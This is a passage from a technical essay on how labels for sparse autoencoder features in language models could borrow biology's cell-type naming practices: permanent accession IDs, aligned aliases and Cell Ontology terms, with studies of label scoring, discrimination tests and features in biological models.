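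A "plural nouns" feature with a detection score of 0.95 would drop to about 0.009, because 101 features share that label.

The penalty is too harsh on small groups. If two features share an accurate label that scores 0.95, each feature's score drops to 0.475. A unique label that does no better than guessing keeps its score of 0.5, assuming that half the test texts activate the feature. The accurate label would therefore rank below the useless one. The penalty also treats near-duplicate features, which ought to share a label, the same as unrelated features that share a vague one.

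The penalty is also very easy to avoid. Changing the labels to "plural nouns 1", "plural nouns 2" and so on would remove it completely without helping anyone predict what the features respond to. The size of a label group is more useful as a warning that some labels need closer attention, and would make a poor target for training or ranking labellers.

### Tests with similar texts

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones, which exposes labels that are too broad. They also write labels in a structured format with several components and refine them over repeated rounds. Both changes improved the labels.

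Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to features that supposedly represent reasoning. They suspect that some of these features respond to surface cues that often accompany reasoning. To check, they insert tokens into texts to see whether the tokens alone can activate a feature, and they use a language model to help find counterexamples to its label.

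In practice, close negatives and discrimination scores will often catch the same labels, although McCann argues that they deal with different faults because close negatives don't come from particular neighbouring features. A sentence about a barge on the Mississippi is a close negative for the European river feature, whether or not anyone knows that a shipping feature activates on it. Close negatives may miss an important neighbour, however, and when a label fails, the test doesn't show which other feature the label fits.

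### Training models to write labels

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained language models to write labels directly from a feature's direction. They inserted the direction into the labelling model's activations at a marked place in a prompt, and first trained the model to reproduce existing labels from Neuronpedia. The model then wrote six candidate labels for each feature. Another model wrote four short texts that fitted each candidate, and the researchers measured how strongly those texts activated the feature. They trained the labelling model to prefer the candidate whose texts activated the feature most strongly over a plausible one that did worse, and repeated the process once.

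This helped with some very broad labels. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written to fit it did not activate the feature. The new label named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries, and a text based on it activated the feature strongly. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 58% of the texts written from the new labels reached at least half of the feature's highest recorded activation, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's standard labels and 56% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

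The training can still reward broad labels, because it scores each candidate by the best of its four texts. If a third of all texts about rivers activated the European river feature, at least one of the four texts generated from the label "rivers" would activate it 80% of the time.

He and colleagues also tested for shared meanings among 2,000 features. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many were also among the 10% with the most similar labels. The share was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's standard labels, 6.7% for Claude's and 3.7% for their own. We would expect 10% if labels were unrelated to directions, so the standard labels did worse than chance. However, this test covers only the pairs that should be easiest to tell apart. For neighbours, the paper gives just one example, in which the new labels link one feature to "has" and another mainly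 to "have" and "had". Neuronpedia's labels for the same two features are about possession and the word "have".

A human test in the same paper is the closest anyone has come to running a discrimination score. Three people each read labels for 50 features and, for each feature, chose which of two texts with similar meanings was more likely to activate it. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average.

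| Source of labels | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's standard labels | 31.0 |
| GPT | 37.3 |
| Claude | 40.7 |
| He and colleagues' trained model | 43.7 |

Neuronpedia's standard labels were only moderately better than guessing. The trained model's small lead over Claude could be due to chance, since each average rests on at most 150 judgements. Unlike McCann's proposal, the test doesn't require the non-activating text to activate a known neighbour. The paper's automatic measure of "discriminative activation" is much easier, because its non-activating texts are meant to be unrelated to the label.

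*SAEVerbalizer* also trains a model to write labels from directions, but scores them by whether they agree with Neuronpedia's. If Neuronpedia labels a hundred features "plural nouns", a model that gives all of them that same label gets a perfect score. In the paper's examples, two features whose directions are almost at right angles received the labels "lessons learned" and "lessons". Another unrelated pair received "recent events and time" and "recent events". Some of the model's labels are more exact than Neuronpedia's. For a feature that consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever", the model wrote "forever", while Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states". But the model receives only one feature's direction at a time, so it can't check whether a label also fits another feature.

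### Evidence from a feature's outputs and weights

Some features activate on the same texts, so no description of those texts can separate them. They may still affect the model differently. For example, one plural-noun feature might make "are" and "were" more likely as the next word, while another has a different effect. Some of the annotators' notes that McCann examined mention such predicted words. A label such as "plural nouns, promotes 'are' and 'were'" combines evidence about what activates the feature with evidence about its effect, much as a marker set combines genes.

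Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score, which tests a label by changing the feature's activation and measuring how interpretable the effect on the model's output is. They found that it can explain features that methods based on activating texts miss. McCann accepts that testing effects comes closer to identifying a feature, but points out that one label may correctly predict the effects of several features.

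In a related test, He and colleagues amplify the labelled feature and two random features, one at a time, and have the model write text for each. A judge then picks the text that best matches the label. In the same Llama layer as before, the judge chose correctly for 76% of the trained model's labels and 69% of Neuronpedia's, compared with 33% by chance. Replacing the random features with two close neighbours would turn this test into a discrimination score, showing whether a label separates features by their effects.

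Liu and Deng show how to get some of this evidence without running any text through the model. In Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, they use the SAE's weights together with those of the language model. Let $e_i$ be the encoder weights of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction. Each token $v$ has a vector $E_v$ that represents it as input and a vector $U_v$ that the model uses to predict it as output. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the two scores are

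$$r_i(v) = e_i \cdot E_v \qquad\text{and}\qquad o_i(v) = w_i \cdot U_v.$$

Tokens with high values of $r_i$ tend to activate the feature, and the feature makes tokens with high values of $o_i$ more likely as output. Two features with similar $r_i$ but different $o_i$ respond to similar tokens but promote different ones.

This works best for features tied to particular words. Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and vectors and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualified when judged by their output tokens, although the proportion depends on the thresholds chosen. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the early layers had clear output tokens, but more than half did in the final layer. Clear input tokens followed the opposite pattern, so labellers can expect input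 tokens to be more useful in early layers and output tokens in later ones.

They also checked that the scores predict real effects by switching off features with clear output tokens and measuring the change in the model's score for the top token. For comparison, they did the same with features that lacked such tokens but were active at the same position in the same text. Across 16 sets of tests, the features with clear tokens had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Being active on the same token is therefore weak evidence that two features do the same job.

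Other features mainly affect attention, which lets a model use information from earlier tokens. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly influence which tokens the next layer attends to. Switching these off typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as switching off a matched feature. A label based on activating texts or promoted words would miss this role.

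These experiments compared against specific features, but the researchers matched them on size and position and did not test any labels. A labeller would have to compare features that share a label, because descriptions of outputs can be as vague as descriptions of texts. For example, "promotes singular verbs" was among the most widely shared labels that McCann counted.

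## Giving each unit an identifier separate from its name

Even a good label may need to change. When He and colleagues' model replaced a broad label about web programming with one that names the Dart language, anyone who had referred to that feature only by its old label would have had trouble finding it again. Biologists have the same trouble when someone renames a cluster. If each feature or cluster also has a permanent code, people can still find it by that code however often annotators revise the name.

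The common cell type nomenclature is the Allen Institute's system of codes for brain cells. *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (Miller, Gouwens and colleagues, 2020) describes two naming habits the system was meant to improve on. Some researchers gave new clusters generic names such as "interneuron 1" or "Ex1", which mean nothing outside one paper. Others strung properties together, as in "Neocortex M1 L6 CT pyramidal, *Zfpm2* non-adapt GLU". Both kinds of name work within a single study but make it very hard to compare studies.

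### The model taken from gene records

Gene databases already kept codes separate from names. The human gene TP53, for example, has the code ENSG00000141510 in the Ensembl database. The gene's RNA transcripts have their own codes, which curators track from one version of the reference genome to the next. A committee approves short symbols such as TP53. The "53" comes from an early estimate that the protein's mass was 53,000 daltons, but the true mass is about 44,000. The mistake does little harm because nobody uses the symbol to look up the mass.

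Miller and colleagues borrowed two ideas from this system. They treat each clustering result as a self-contained record with its own unique codes, and they link matching entries across records with a shared symbol. The second idea is harder to apply to cells. Curators can use a gene's position in the genome to check whether two records refer to the same gene, but clusters have no such position, so matching them takes a separate statistical comparison.

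### What each field does

In this nomenclature, a taxonomy is the set of clusters that one algorithm produced from a particular dataset or combination of datasets. A cell set is any tagged group of cells within a taxonomy. It is usually one cluster, but it can also be several related clusters, or all the cells from neurosurgery patients.

A taxonomy ID consists of "CCN", a date, and a final digit that distinguishes taxonomies compiled on the same day. A cell set's accession ID replaces "CCN" with "CS" and adds a number. CS201910120_1 is therefore cell set 1 in taxonomy 0 of 12 October 2019. The table shows most of the record for a rare type of neuron in the human motor cortex.

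| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy ID | CCN201912131 | Identifies the clustering result |
| Accession ID | CS201912131_40 | Identifies the cell set among all taxonomies |
| Cell set label | RNA-seq 040 | Identifies the cell set within its taxonomy |
| Preferred alias | Inh L1-6 SST NPY | Describes the cells |
| Aligned alias | Sst Chodl | Links the cell set to matching ones elsewhere |
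| Structure | Primary motor cortex | Gives the source of the cells |
| Ontology tag | UBERON:0001384 | Gives the source as a standard anatomical code |

The preferred alias is the name that a paper would use. In this example, it describes inhibitory neurons in cortical layers 1 to 6 with the marker genes SST and NPY. A cell set can also have additional aliases, such as "Rosehip" for a type whose preferred alias is "Inh L1-4 LAMP5 LCP2". The assignee and citation fields record who chose an alias and where it was published. If an annotator later adds "basket" to a cell set because of another team's work, readers can see whose judgement that was.

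A cell set has at most one aligned alias, which Miller and colleagues call "analogous to 'gene symbol'". Annotators choose it from a controlled list, and it is meant to be shared between cell sets. The paper lists eight cell sets that contain Sst Chodl neurons, from humans, marmosets, mice and a combined analysis of several species. Some were defined using RNA data, and others using chemical marks on DNA or how tightly the DNA is packed. Seven of the eight have the aligned alias "Sst Chodl", each with a different accession ID. If the sets had only this name, they would be another case of shared labels, but because each has its own ID, the name shows readers which sets to compare.

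The eighth cell set comes from human DNA marks and corresponds to seven RNA clusters, only one of which is Sst Chodl, so the researchers left the set's aligned alias blank and listed the seven clusters as an additional alias. They also gave the turtle brain's excitatory neurons only the broadest aligned alias, because these neurons combine gene activity found in separate cell types in mammals.

An aligned alias can still be wrong, because whoever fills in the field relies on a comparison that may be mistaken. The accession ID remains valid even then, because it doesn't depend on similarity.

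### Names with numbers

For cells of the mammalian cortex, Miller and colleagues also proposed a format for the aligned alias. In "L2/3 IT 4", "L2/3" refers to the cortical layers containing the cell bodies. "IT" stands for intratelencephalic, meaning the neurons' output fibres stay within the telencephalon, the large front part of the brain that includes the cortex. "Pvalb 3" is a type of inhibitory neuron from a group named after a marker gene. Other cells get a broad class and a number, as in "Microglia 2", and familiar historical names such as "Chandelier" can still be used.

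In a cell type name like "Pvalb 3", the word describes what the type has in common with related types, and the number distinguishes it from them. The number has no other meaning, so "Pvalb 3" need not have more Pvalb activity than "Pvalb 2". The number reliably identifies a type only within one taxonomy, or among taxonomies whose annotators took the name from the same reference. Otherwise, two teams could use "Pvalb 3" for different cells.

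The mouse brain atlas described in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* uses longer names built on a similar principle. It names each subclass after its main brain regions, its main neurotransmitter and sometimes one or two marker genes. It then adds a number for each supertype within the subclass and puts a cluster number at the front. In "0001 CLA-EPd-CTX Car3 Glut_1", the cluster number is followed by three regions, the gene Car3, the neurotransmitter glutamate and the supertype number. Clusters 0002, 0003 and 0004 have the same name apart from the number at the front.

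Even these names are not quite unique. The Allen Institute's *10x RNA-seq clustering analysis and annotation (CCN20230722)*, a guide to the atlas's data files, points out that "0001 CLA-EPd-CTX Car3 Glut_1" is the name of both a cluster and the supertype that contains it. Names at both levels start with a number, and clusters and supertypes are numbered separately from 0001. This is the only clash, because the first supertype contains four clusters and the cluster numbers stay ahead of the supertype numbers after that. The guide advises users to count by code instead of by name.

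### Whether the scheme has lasted

The Allen Institute still gives codes to new taxonomies, but it has not developed the nomenclature much. Its *Cluster annotations* page includes a taxonomy code dated 31 January 2026, while its *Common Cell Type Nomenclature* page describes a version from July 2021. An older copy of the nomenclature page says that version made only minor updates to the 2020 one. The nomenclature page also acknowledges that the scheme is "still far from a true community standard" and lacks the central governance that gene symbols have.

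The format of the codes has become less consistent. The mouse atlas has the code CCN20230722, which lacks the final digit that the 2020 format requires. A taxonomy from 2025 is listed as CCN202510310 on one Allen Institute page and CCN20251031 on another. A person can guess that both codes refer to the same taxonomy, but a program that looks for exact matches would treat them as two.

The field names have changed meaning too. In the 2020 scheme, an alias was a readable name and a label was a short code for use within one taxonomy. In the mouse atlas files, the label is the permanent code and a cluster's alias is a plain number. Each cluster also has two permanent codes, in different tables. CS20230722_0001 refers to the cluster with alias 1, which has 727 cells and the name "0326 L2 IT PPP-APr Glut_3". CS20230722_CLUS_0001 refers to the cluster with alias 128, which has 4,262 cells and the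 name "0001 CLA-EPd-CTX Car3 Glut_1". Each full code identifies one cluster, but if either is shortened to "cluster 0001", a reader could look up the wrong cells.

The 2025 taxonomy still follows the most important rule, that a new clustering gets new codes. Researchers combined the atlas's data with data that the Broad Institute had divided into 5,030 clusters, and clustered everything again. This produced 6,721 clusters, according to the Allen Institute's *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain integrated taxonomy* page. None of them reuses a code from the 5,322 older clusters, so a paper that cites a 2023 code still refers to the same cells. The 2023 taxonomy also has a permanent web address, according to Zeng's *Whole Mouse Brain Taxonomy*.

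### Names that outlive their meaning

Without codes, researchers have to use descriptive names as identifiers, and the descriptions can stop being true. "L4 IT" neurons got their name because their cell bodies lie in layer 4 of the cortex and their fibres stay within the telencephalon. But Tan and colleagues point out that recent papers describe "L4 IT" types in regions with no layer 4. This happens when software compares the gene activity of new cells with an annotated reference and copies the name of the closest match, even if the new cells are in a different location.

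The similarity behind such a name can still be real and interesting. Miller and colleagues report that the primary motor cortex contains neurons resembling those of layer 4, even though anatomists see no clear layer 4 there. Calling them layer 4 neurons correctly indicates which cells they resemble but gives the wrong location.

"VIP" neurons have a similar problem. They were named for producing vasoactive intestinal peptide, but Tan and colleagues found published "VIP" types in which the VIP gene is no more active than in many types without "VIP" in their names. Someone who searched an atlas by name for cells that produce the peptide would therefore collect some of the wrong ones. The problem is even clearer in turtles, where Miller and colleagues gave some neurons the aligned alias "PVALB" because they correspond to a mammalian group of that name, while noting that reptiles don't express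 the PVALB marker gene.

One proposed remedy was to add "-like" to a type's name, as in "L4 IT-like", if some of its subtypes lacked a property in the name. Editors tried this in the Provisional Cell Ontology, an extension of a shared vocabulary of cell types. Tan and colleagues object that these names don't match what researchers write.

The suffix "-like" has other weaknesses. It doesn't show which property is missing, so "L4 IT-like" could mean cells in another layer or with different connections. The name also depends on the subtypes known so far, and finding one exception could force editors to rename the whole type. Other researchers use "-like" for any loose resemblance, as Nissen and colleagues did with "RGL-like" and "IPC-like", and both names ended up on several clusters.

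Tan and colleagues would instead keep the familiar name and record the properties separately. Editors would link a "VIP" type to VIP expression only if the gene is active above background level, and would explain exceptions in a comment. This treats "VIP" much as biologists treat "TP53", and it is the better solution because editors can correct the record without changing the name. But it depends on people checking the record, and neuroscientists are far more likely to take "VIP" literally than geneticists are to take "53" literally.

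### Identifiers for features

Interpretability researchers already have most of what they need for a similar system. Neuronpedia files each feature under its model, its dictionary and its position in that dictionary, called its index. The dictionary's name usually includes the layer. For example, "12-gemmascope-res-16k" is a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12. The site stores labels separately, along with the person or language model that wrote them. A feature can therefore have several labels, and adding another doesn't change its index.

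Researchers have to name the exact dictionary a feature comes from, because the model, layer and index may not be enough to identify it. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection includes several dictionaries of the same size for the same layer, trained to different levels of sparsity. Feature 429 in one of them has no special connection to feature 429 in another.

The same is true if someone retrains a dictionary from a new random starting point. The order in which an SAE adds up its features makes no difference to the result. If $\pi$ is any reordering of the numbers from 1 to $n$, then

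$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i w_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{\pi(i)} w_{\pi(i)}.$$

The sparsity penalty is also the same whatever order the features are in, so the training objective doesn't favor any position for a given feature. If two training runs found the same 16,384 features but arranged them at random, on average only one feature would have the same index in both. Real training runs also differ in which features they find, and matching features across runs is a separate task.

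A retrained dictionary therefore needs a new identifier, just as a new clustering does. If its owner replaced the old file but kept the name, every published index would still lead to a feature, but almost always the wrong one, and readers would get no error message. Continuing to train a dictionary is less disruptive because the features start in their old positions, but their directions can still change, so the new version should have its own identifier too.

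### A record for a "plural nouns" feature

The nomenclature's fields need little adaptation for features. The record below is for an invented feature in a dictionary dated 15 January 2026. "FD" stands for the dictionary and "FT" for the feature.

| Field in the nomenclature | Entry for the feature |
|---|---|
| Taxonomy ID | FD202601150 |
| Accession ID | FT202601150_4127 |
| Cell set label | L12 4127 |
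| Preferred alias | plural nouns in algebra |
| Additional alias | plural nouns |
| Aligned alias | Blank |
| Structure | Gemma 2 2B, output of layer 12 |
| Ontology tag | Blank |
| Alias assignee | Preferred alias: a named annotator. Additional alias: a language model, with its version |
| Alias citation | The paper or label file that introduced each alias |

The aligned alias is blank because no reference dictionary exists to match the feature against. If researchers agreed on one, the alias might become "Plural noun 3", and features in other dictionaries could share that alias. The ontology tag is blank because interpretability researchers have no standard vocabulary to take it from.

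Keeping "plural nouns" as an alias is useful even if a hundred other features share it. A search for the phrase would return all of them, and the accession ID would identify a single one. A researcher repeating an experiment on "the plural-noun feature" would know from the ID which feature to switch off.

Many experiments switch off several features at once, and the nomenclature can also identify groups. In a taxonomy of another region of the human cortex, a group of six related cell types has the cell set label "MTG 001–006" and its own accession ID. A set of plural-noun features could likewise have a group ID with a fixed list of members. That would suit features that seem to be fragments of one concept, since a paper could cite the group without merging them. If someone later added a feature, the new list would need a new ID.

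### What a code leaves out

A code identifies a unit unambiguously but does not describe it. A judge who saw only "FT202601150_4127" could not predict which texts activate the feature, so the code's detection score would be no better than chance.

Having a code also doesn't show that a unit is meaningful. The mouse atlas paper warns that some of its clusters may not be true cell types, although every cluster has an accession number. The noisy features that Kim and colleagues found all have an index too. Two near-duplicate features would have different codes, and nothing in the codes would indicate that the features are similar.

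Mistakes are harder to notice in a code than in a name. The Allen Institute's guide to the mouse atlas leaves the last digit off one of its own codes, "CS20230722_CLUS_000", in the passage that advises people to use codes. Writing the name next to the code, as in "plural nouns in algebra (FT202601150_4127)", makes such errors easier to catch. If a wrong digit led to a feature for French verbs, the reader would see that the feature didn't match the name.

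## Placing units in a shared vocabulary

A permanent code shows which unit someone means, but not what kind it is. Biologists record the kind with an ontology, a controlled vocabulary whose terms have fixed identifiers, definitions and stated relations to one another. Many clusters can share an ontology term without confusion if each also has its own code.

### What a Cell Ontology term contains

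The Cell Ontology, first released in 2004, is a widely used vocabulary of cell types. Tan and colleagues, who help maintain it, count 3,228 terms and 3,205 synonyms in its December 2025 release. The table shows the main parts of the term for the type 2 cells of the lung's air sacs.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CL:0002063 |
| Name | Pulmonary alveolar type 2 cell |
| Synonym | Type II pneumocyte |
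| Definition | A paragraph on the cell's location, shape and role, with references |
| Parents | Alveolar epithelial cell; cuboidal epithelial cell |
| Location | The lining of the air sacs |
| Function | Surfactant homeostasis (keeping up the fluid that coats the sacs) |
| Characteristic part | Alveolar lamellar body |

The location comes from Uberon, an ontology of anatomy. The function and the cell part come from the Gene Ontology, which describes what genes and their products do. These links let annotators check a cluster's markers against the genes that biologists have recorded for the same function or part. Tan and colleagues compared two marker databases with the ontology this way and found 600 markers that connect 136 cell types to functions or structures in their definitions. These connections are useful but cover only a small part of the ontology.

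The type 2 cell has two parents because biologists group cells both by location and by shape. The other epithelial cells of the air sacs are flat, so neither parent includes the other. In a tree that allowed only one parent per term, an editor would have to choose between the two groupings.

Editors write the links in a formal language, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from them. For example, the ontology once classified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, as epithelial cells, though most biologists regard the two as separate. When editors changed that classification, the reasoner moved more than 40 cell types to new positions.

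A statement about a term also applies to every term below it, so mistakes can spread. An earlier version of the ontology placed taste receptor cells in the tongue, but insects have taste receptor cells and no tongue. Editors now record which groups of animals have a cell type so the reasoner can flag such errors.

### Labels that are true but general

Suppose an annotator recognises a cluster as T cells but can't tell which kind. The term "T cell" is less specific than the annotator would like, but it is still true. In general, let $D(t)$ be the set that contains the term $t$ and every term below it. If a cell's exact type is $u$, the label $t$ is true of it whenever

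$$u \in D(t).$$

CELLxGENE, a public collection of more than a thousand single-cell datasets, requires submitters to use Cell Ontology terms. A search for $t$ returns data labelled with any term in $D(t)$. For example, the site's combined map of human T cells draws on data labelled with more than 60 different terms.

Some clusters have to share a term, because the mouse brain atlas alone has 5,322 clusters, more than the Cell Ontology has terms for all tissues. An annotator could also give the three subtypes of proximal tubule cell in the kidney data the same general term, which would be correct for each. Readers who want more detail can look up the narrower terms in the ontology, which they can't do for a neural-network feature labeled "plural nouns".

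A general term doesn't show why the annotator chose it. The annotator may have been unsure, the cluster may contain several subtypes, or the ontology may not have a narrower term yet. Each reason calls for a different remedy, so annotators should record it along with the term.

### From tuft cells to plural nouns

Tuft cells have a brush-like tuft on their exposed surface. They sense chemicals and influence immune responses in the gut, the airways, the thymus and several other organs. The ontology used to cover them patchily, with some types missing and others tied only to a vague location. Editors added 12 terms and revised the others, which gave 23 terms covering 10 organs. The narrower terms follow a common pattern:

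$$\text{tuft cell of organ } X = \text{tuft cell} + \text{part of an epithelium of } X.$$

A search for tuft cells now finds all of them, and someone who studies the thymus can find the specific term for tuft cells there. The definitions also record differences other than location. Tuft cells in the thymus have tiny projections on their sides and carry proteins that present molecular fragments to T cells. Humans and rats have tuft cells in the pancreas. Mice normally don't, but they can develop them there after an injury.

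The same pattern could organise the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" in the collection that McCann analysed. They come from 18 components, each in a single layer and with its own dictionary. The terms below are invented.

| Term | Parents | What the definition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plural-noun feature | Noun feature; grammatical-number feature | Activates mainly on plural nouns |
| Plural-animate-noun feature | Plural-noun feature; animate-noun feature | Only nouns for people and animals |
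| Plural-noun feature of layer 12 | Plural-noun feature | Belongs to the dictionary for the output of layer 12 |

A search for the first term would return the 101 features labelled "plural nouns" as well as the 36 labelled "plural animate nouns", which an exact-label search misses.

Location distinguishes these features less well than it distinguishes tuft cells, because knowing a feature's location still leaves at least five or six candidates on average. Definitions would therefore need to include other distinguishing properties, such as a preference for nouns in algebra.

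Editors could also easily repeat the mistake about taste receptor cells. If an editor recorded that plural-noun features promote plural verbs, every narrower term would inherit the claim, including terms for features that don't. Editors should record an effect on the output under the general term only if all the features below it share that effect.

Layers also differ from organs in that they process the same token one after another. McCann suggests that a model may represent a concept in several layers as part of routing or refining information. Features in different layers could then be steps in a single process, and their terms should record what each step does. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines features that are active unusually often, and finds mostly structural features in early layers, features for meaning in middle layers, and features tied to the model's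 output in the last ones. If plural-noun features follow the same pattern, an early one might respond to a word's form while a late one raises the probability of "are" and "were".

### Admitting types known from gene activity

Most Cell Ontology terms are based on a cell's structure, function or well-established molecules. Many clusters, especially of neurons, have no such known properties, and a single marker gene is a poor substitute. In one study of the human brain, the top marker for an inhibitory cluster called In1 was the gene CNR1, but another study found seven inhibitory types that expressed it.

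In *Cell type discovery using single-cell transcriptomics*, Aevermann, Novotny and colleagues (2018) propose a standard form for defining cell types that combines a parent term, the source of the sample, and the smallest set of marker genes that identifies the type. For example, they define the rosehip neuron as a human inhibitory neuron from layer 1 of a particular region of the cortex that selectively expresses KIT, NTNG1 and POU6F2. These markers separate rosehip neurons from 15 other clusters in a small piece of brain, but that doesn't show that they would work elsewhere.

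The Cell Ontology's editors now admit a type defined mainly by gene activity only if it appears in an atlas that integrates data from several sources, or in several independent atlases. Researchers in the field must also agree on the reference dataset, usually through an organisation such as the Human Cell Atlas. The editors ask for other kinds of evidence, such as location, shape or function, where it is available. They treat every match between a cluster and a known cell type as a hypothesis and document the evidence for it.

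The definition of an admitted type links to its cells in a specific version of the reference dataset. Without the version, a later clustering could change which cells the term refers to. The definition also includes a marker set chosen by NS-Forest, with the species, the tissue, and the set's precision, recall and F-beta score. Some marker sets score poorly, and the published scores let users decide whether the markers are good enough for their purpose.

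Atlases that are still changing quickly don't meet these conditions. Tan, Kir and colleagues (2023), in *Brain Data Standards*, developed a way to build terms directly from atlas data, which led to the Provisional Cell Ontology. The first terms covered the motor cortex. *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem* explains that these finer terms extend the Cell Ontology, so data labelled with them can still be combined with data that use the Cell Ontology itself.

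A provisional type can later move into the main ontology. According to *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia*, editors have begun adding all the cell types from a large group of brain atlases. The atlases already have their own standard names and hierarchies, but platforms such as CELLxGENE need one vocabulary that works for every tissue and species.

### Why properties cannot define a Lamp5 Lhx6 neuron

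Two types of inhibitory neuron in the human cortex express the gene LAMP5. One of them, the Lamp5 Lhx6 neuron, also expresses LHX6. An editor might define the other, the Lamp5 neuron, as any inhibitory cortical neuron that comes from a certain part of the embryonic brain and expresses LAMP5. Every Lamp5 Lhx6 neuron meets that definition, so a reasoner would classify the type as a kind of Lamp5 neuron. In the reference data, however, the two types form separate clusters.

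Tan and colleagues conclude that for such types, the hierarchy based on overall gene activity should take priority over listed properties. An editor could instead add "and does not express LHX6" to the definition of a Lamp5 neuron. Aevermann and colleagues used unexpressed genes in some of their definitions, and doing so here would probably give the right result. But the boundary came from clustering on many genes, and a link to the reference cells records it directly. The extra condition would only be an attempt to reproduce it, and the next exception would require another condition.

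Hierarchies based on gene activity have a drawback too, because a marker that reliably identifies a broad group may be inactive in a rare type within it. The rare type therefore shouldn't inherit every statement about the group. Tan and colleagues suggest storing such statements as notes that the reasoning software doesn't pass down to subtypes, or replacing "is a kind of" with a weaker relation.

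Feature absorption creates the same difficulty. The concept "children" belongs under plural nouns, but if a narrower feature has absorbed that word, the general plural-noun feature doesn't activate on it, so the narrower feature's activations are not a subset of the general feature's. An ontology for features would therefore have to keep relations between concepts separate from claims about when features activate.

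### Ontology terms on features of biological models

Researchers have already attached ontology terms to SAE features in models of cells and proteins. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two networks each trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. A gene in a cell is roughly equivalent to a token in a text. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and looked for terms that applied to more of them than expected by chance. The terms came from the Gene Ontology and four other databases of related genes.

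Suppose the database covers $N$ genes, of which $K$ belong to a term, and $k$ of the feature's 20 genes are among them. The probability of at least that many by chance is

$$p = \sum_{j=k}^{20} \frac{\binom{K}{j}\binom{N-K}{20-j}}{\binom{N}{20}}.$$

If we drew 20 genes at random from 10,000, we would expect 0.2 of them to belong to a term that covers 100. The probability of five or more is about one in a million, low enough to stay significant after correcting for tests of thousands of terms. But two features could each match the same term on five genes, with none of those genes in common, so the term would be true of both without showing how they differ.

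Schuster built a similar pipeline, scFeatureLens, in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024). It compares cells in which a feature is most active with cells in which the feature is inactive, finds the genes whose predicted activity differs, and searches for matching Gene Ontology terms. Schuster applied it to Geneformer and to multiDGD, a much smaller model, using human bone marrow cells for both.

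| Model | Study | Active features | Share with at least one term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | Kendiukhov | 82,525 | 52.4% |
| scGPT | Kendiukhov | 24,527 | 31.0% |
| Geneformer | Schuster | 7,073 | 74.8% |
| multiDGD | Schuster | 5,318 | 82.3% |

The two figures for Geneformer show how much these shares depend on the procedure. Schuster recorded every term with a p-value below 0.01, which is lenient when a pipeline tests thousands of terms, while Kendiukhov corrected for the number of tests. The studies also used different cells and different parts of the model. Within Kendiukhov's study, the Geneformer features came from a single line of cancer cells and the scGPT features from immune, kidney and lung cells, so the gap between 52.4% and 31.0% may not be due to the models. Within Geneformer, the share fell from 59% in the first layer to 45% in a middle one, then partly recovered. Kendiukhov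 suggests that the middle layers carry out intermediate steps that are harder to match to a single term.

Some terms are fairly specific. Among Kendiukhov's examples from Geneformer's first layer, one feature matches DNA replication and repair, another a late stage of the cell cycle, and a third the separation of chromosomes. These processes are closely related, and a vaguer labeller might have called all three "cell division". The most common terms in Schuster's results are much broader, and include "immune response" and "inflammatory response" for multiDGD, and "translation", the process by which cells make proteins, for Geneformer.

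Many features shared the same terms. In multiDGD, one term applied to more than 2,500 of the 4,374 labelled features, so learning that a feature has it provides at most $\log_2(4374/2500) = 0.8$ bits. Labelled features had an average of 95.5 terms each, drawn from a list of 2,499, so the average term applied to about 170 features. In Geneformer, labelled features had an average of 48.7 terms each, and the average term applied to about 100 features. A feature's full set of terms could still be unique, as a combination of marker genes can be, but a label with 95 terms is too long to read easily.

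Schuster got more specific terms from narrower comparisons. In a separate analysis by hand, Schuster took three features, each most active in a different type of B cell, and compared each one only within that type. The results pointed to a response to the signalling protein interferon beta for one feature, a chemical change linked to cell ageing for another, and the detection of microbes for the third. A comparison with all other cells mostly shows what related units share, as it does with marker genes.

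Kendiukhov also tested whether a feature's term matches its effect on the model's predictions. When 50 labelled Geneformer features were switched off one at a time, predictions typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes covered by the feature's term as for other genes. The same test on scGPT found no difference, but this is weak evidence about scGPT's labels because the test had to replace the real gene activity with a constant value. The terms are also not evidence that a model represents how a process is controlled. When experimenters turned down 48 regulatory genes one at a time, Geneformer's features responded in a way that matched the gene's known targets for only three of them.

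In protein models, many features also share the same concept. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found up to 2,548 features per layer that correlated strongly with known biological concepts, but these features covered at most 143 concepts. The layer with the most features therefore had an average of about 18 or more per concept. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, matched 10,240 features against more than 20 sources of annotations, including hierarchical codes. Some features picked out finer patterns than the databases describe, so even an accurate term would be too general for them.

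### Candidates for a language-model vocabulary

Describing a language-model feature requires terms for what it responds to and what it does. Linguists already have vocabularies for much of what features respond to. Universal Dependencies, a scheme for marking grammar in many languages, has standard tags for number and gender, and WordNet, a large database of English, arranges word meanings from general to specific. The largest label groups in McCann's collection all concern number or gender, so existing grammatical terms would cover much of what those labels describe. Neither resource has a term for "promotes singular verbs", because that describes an effect inside a model.

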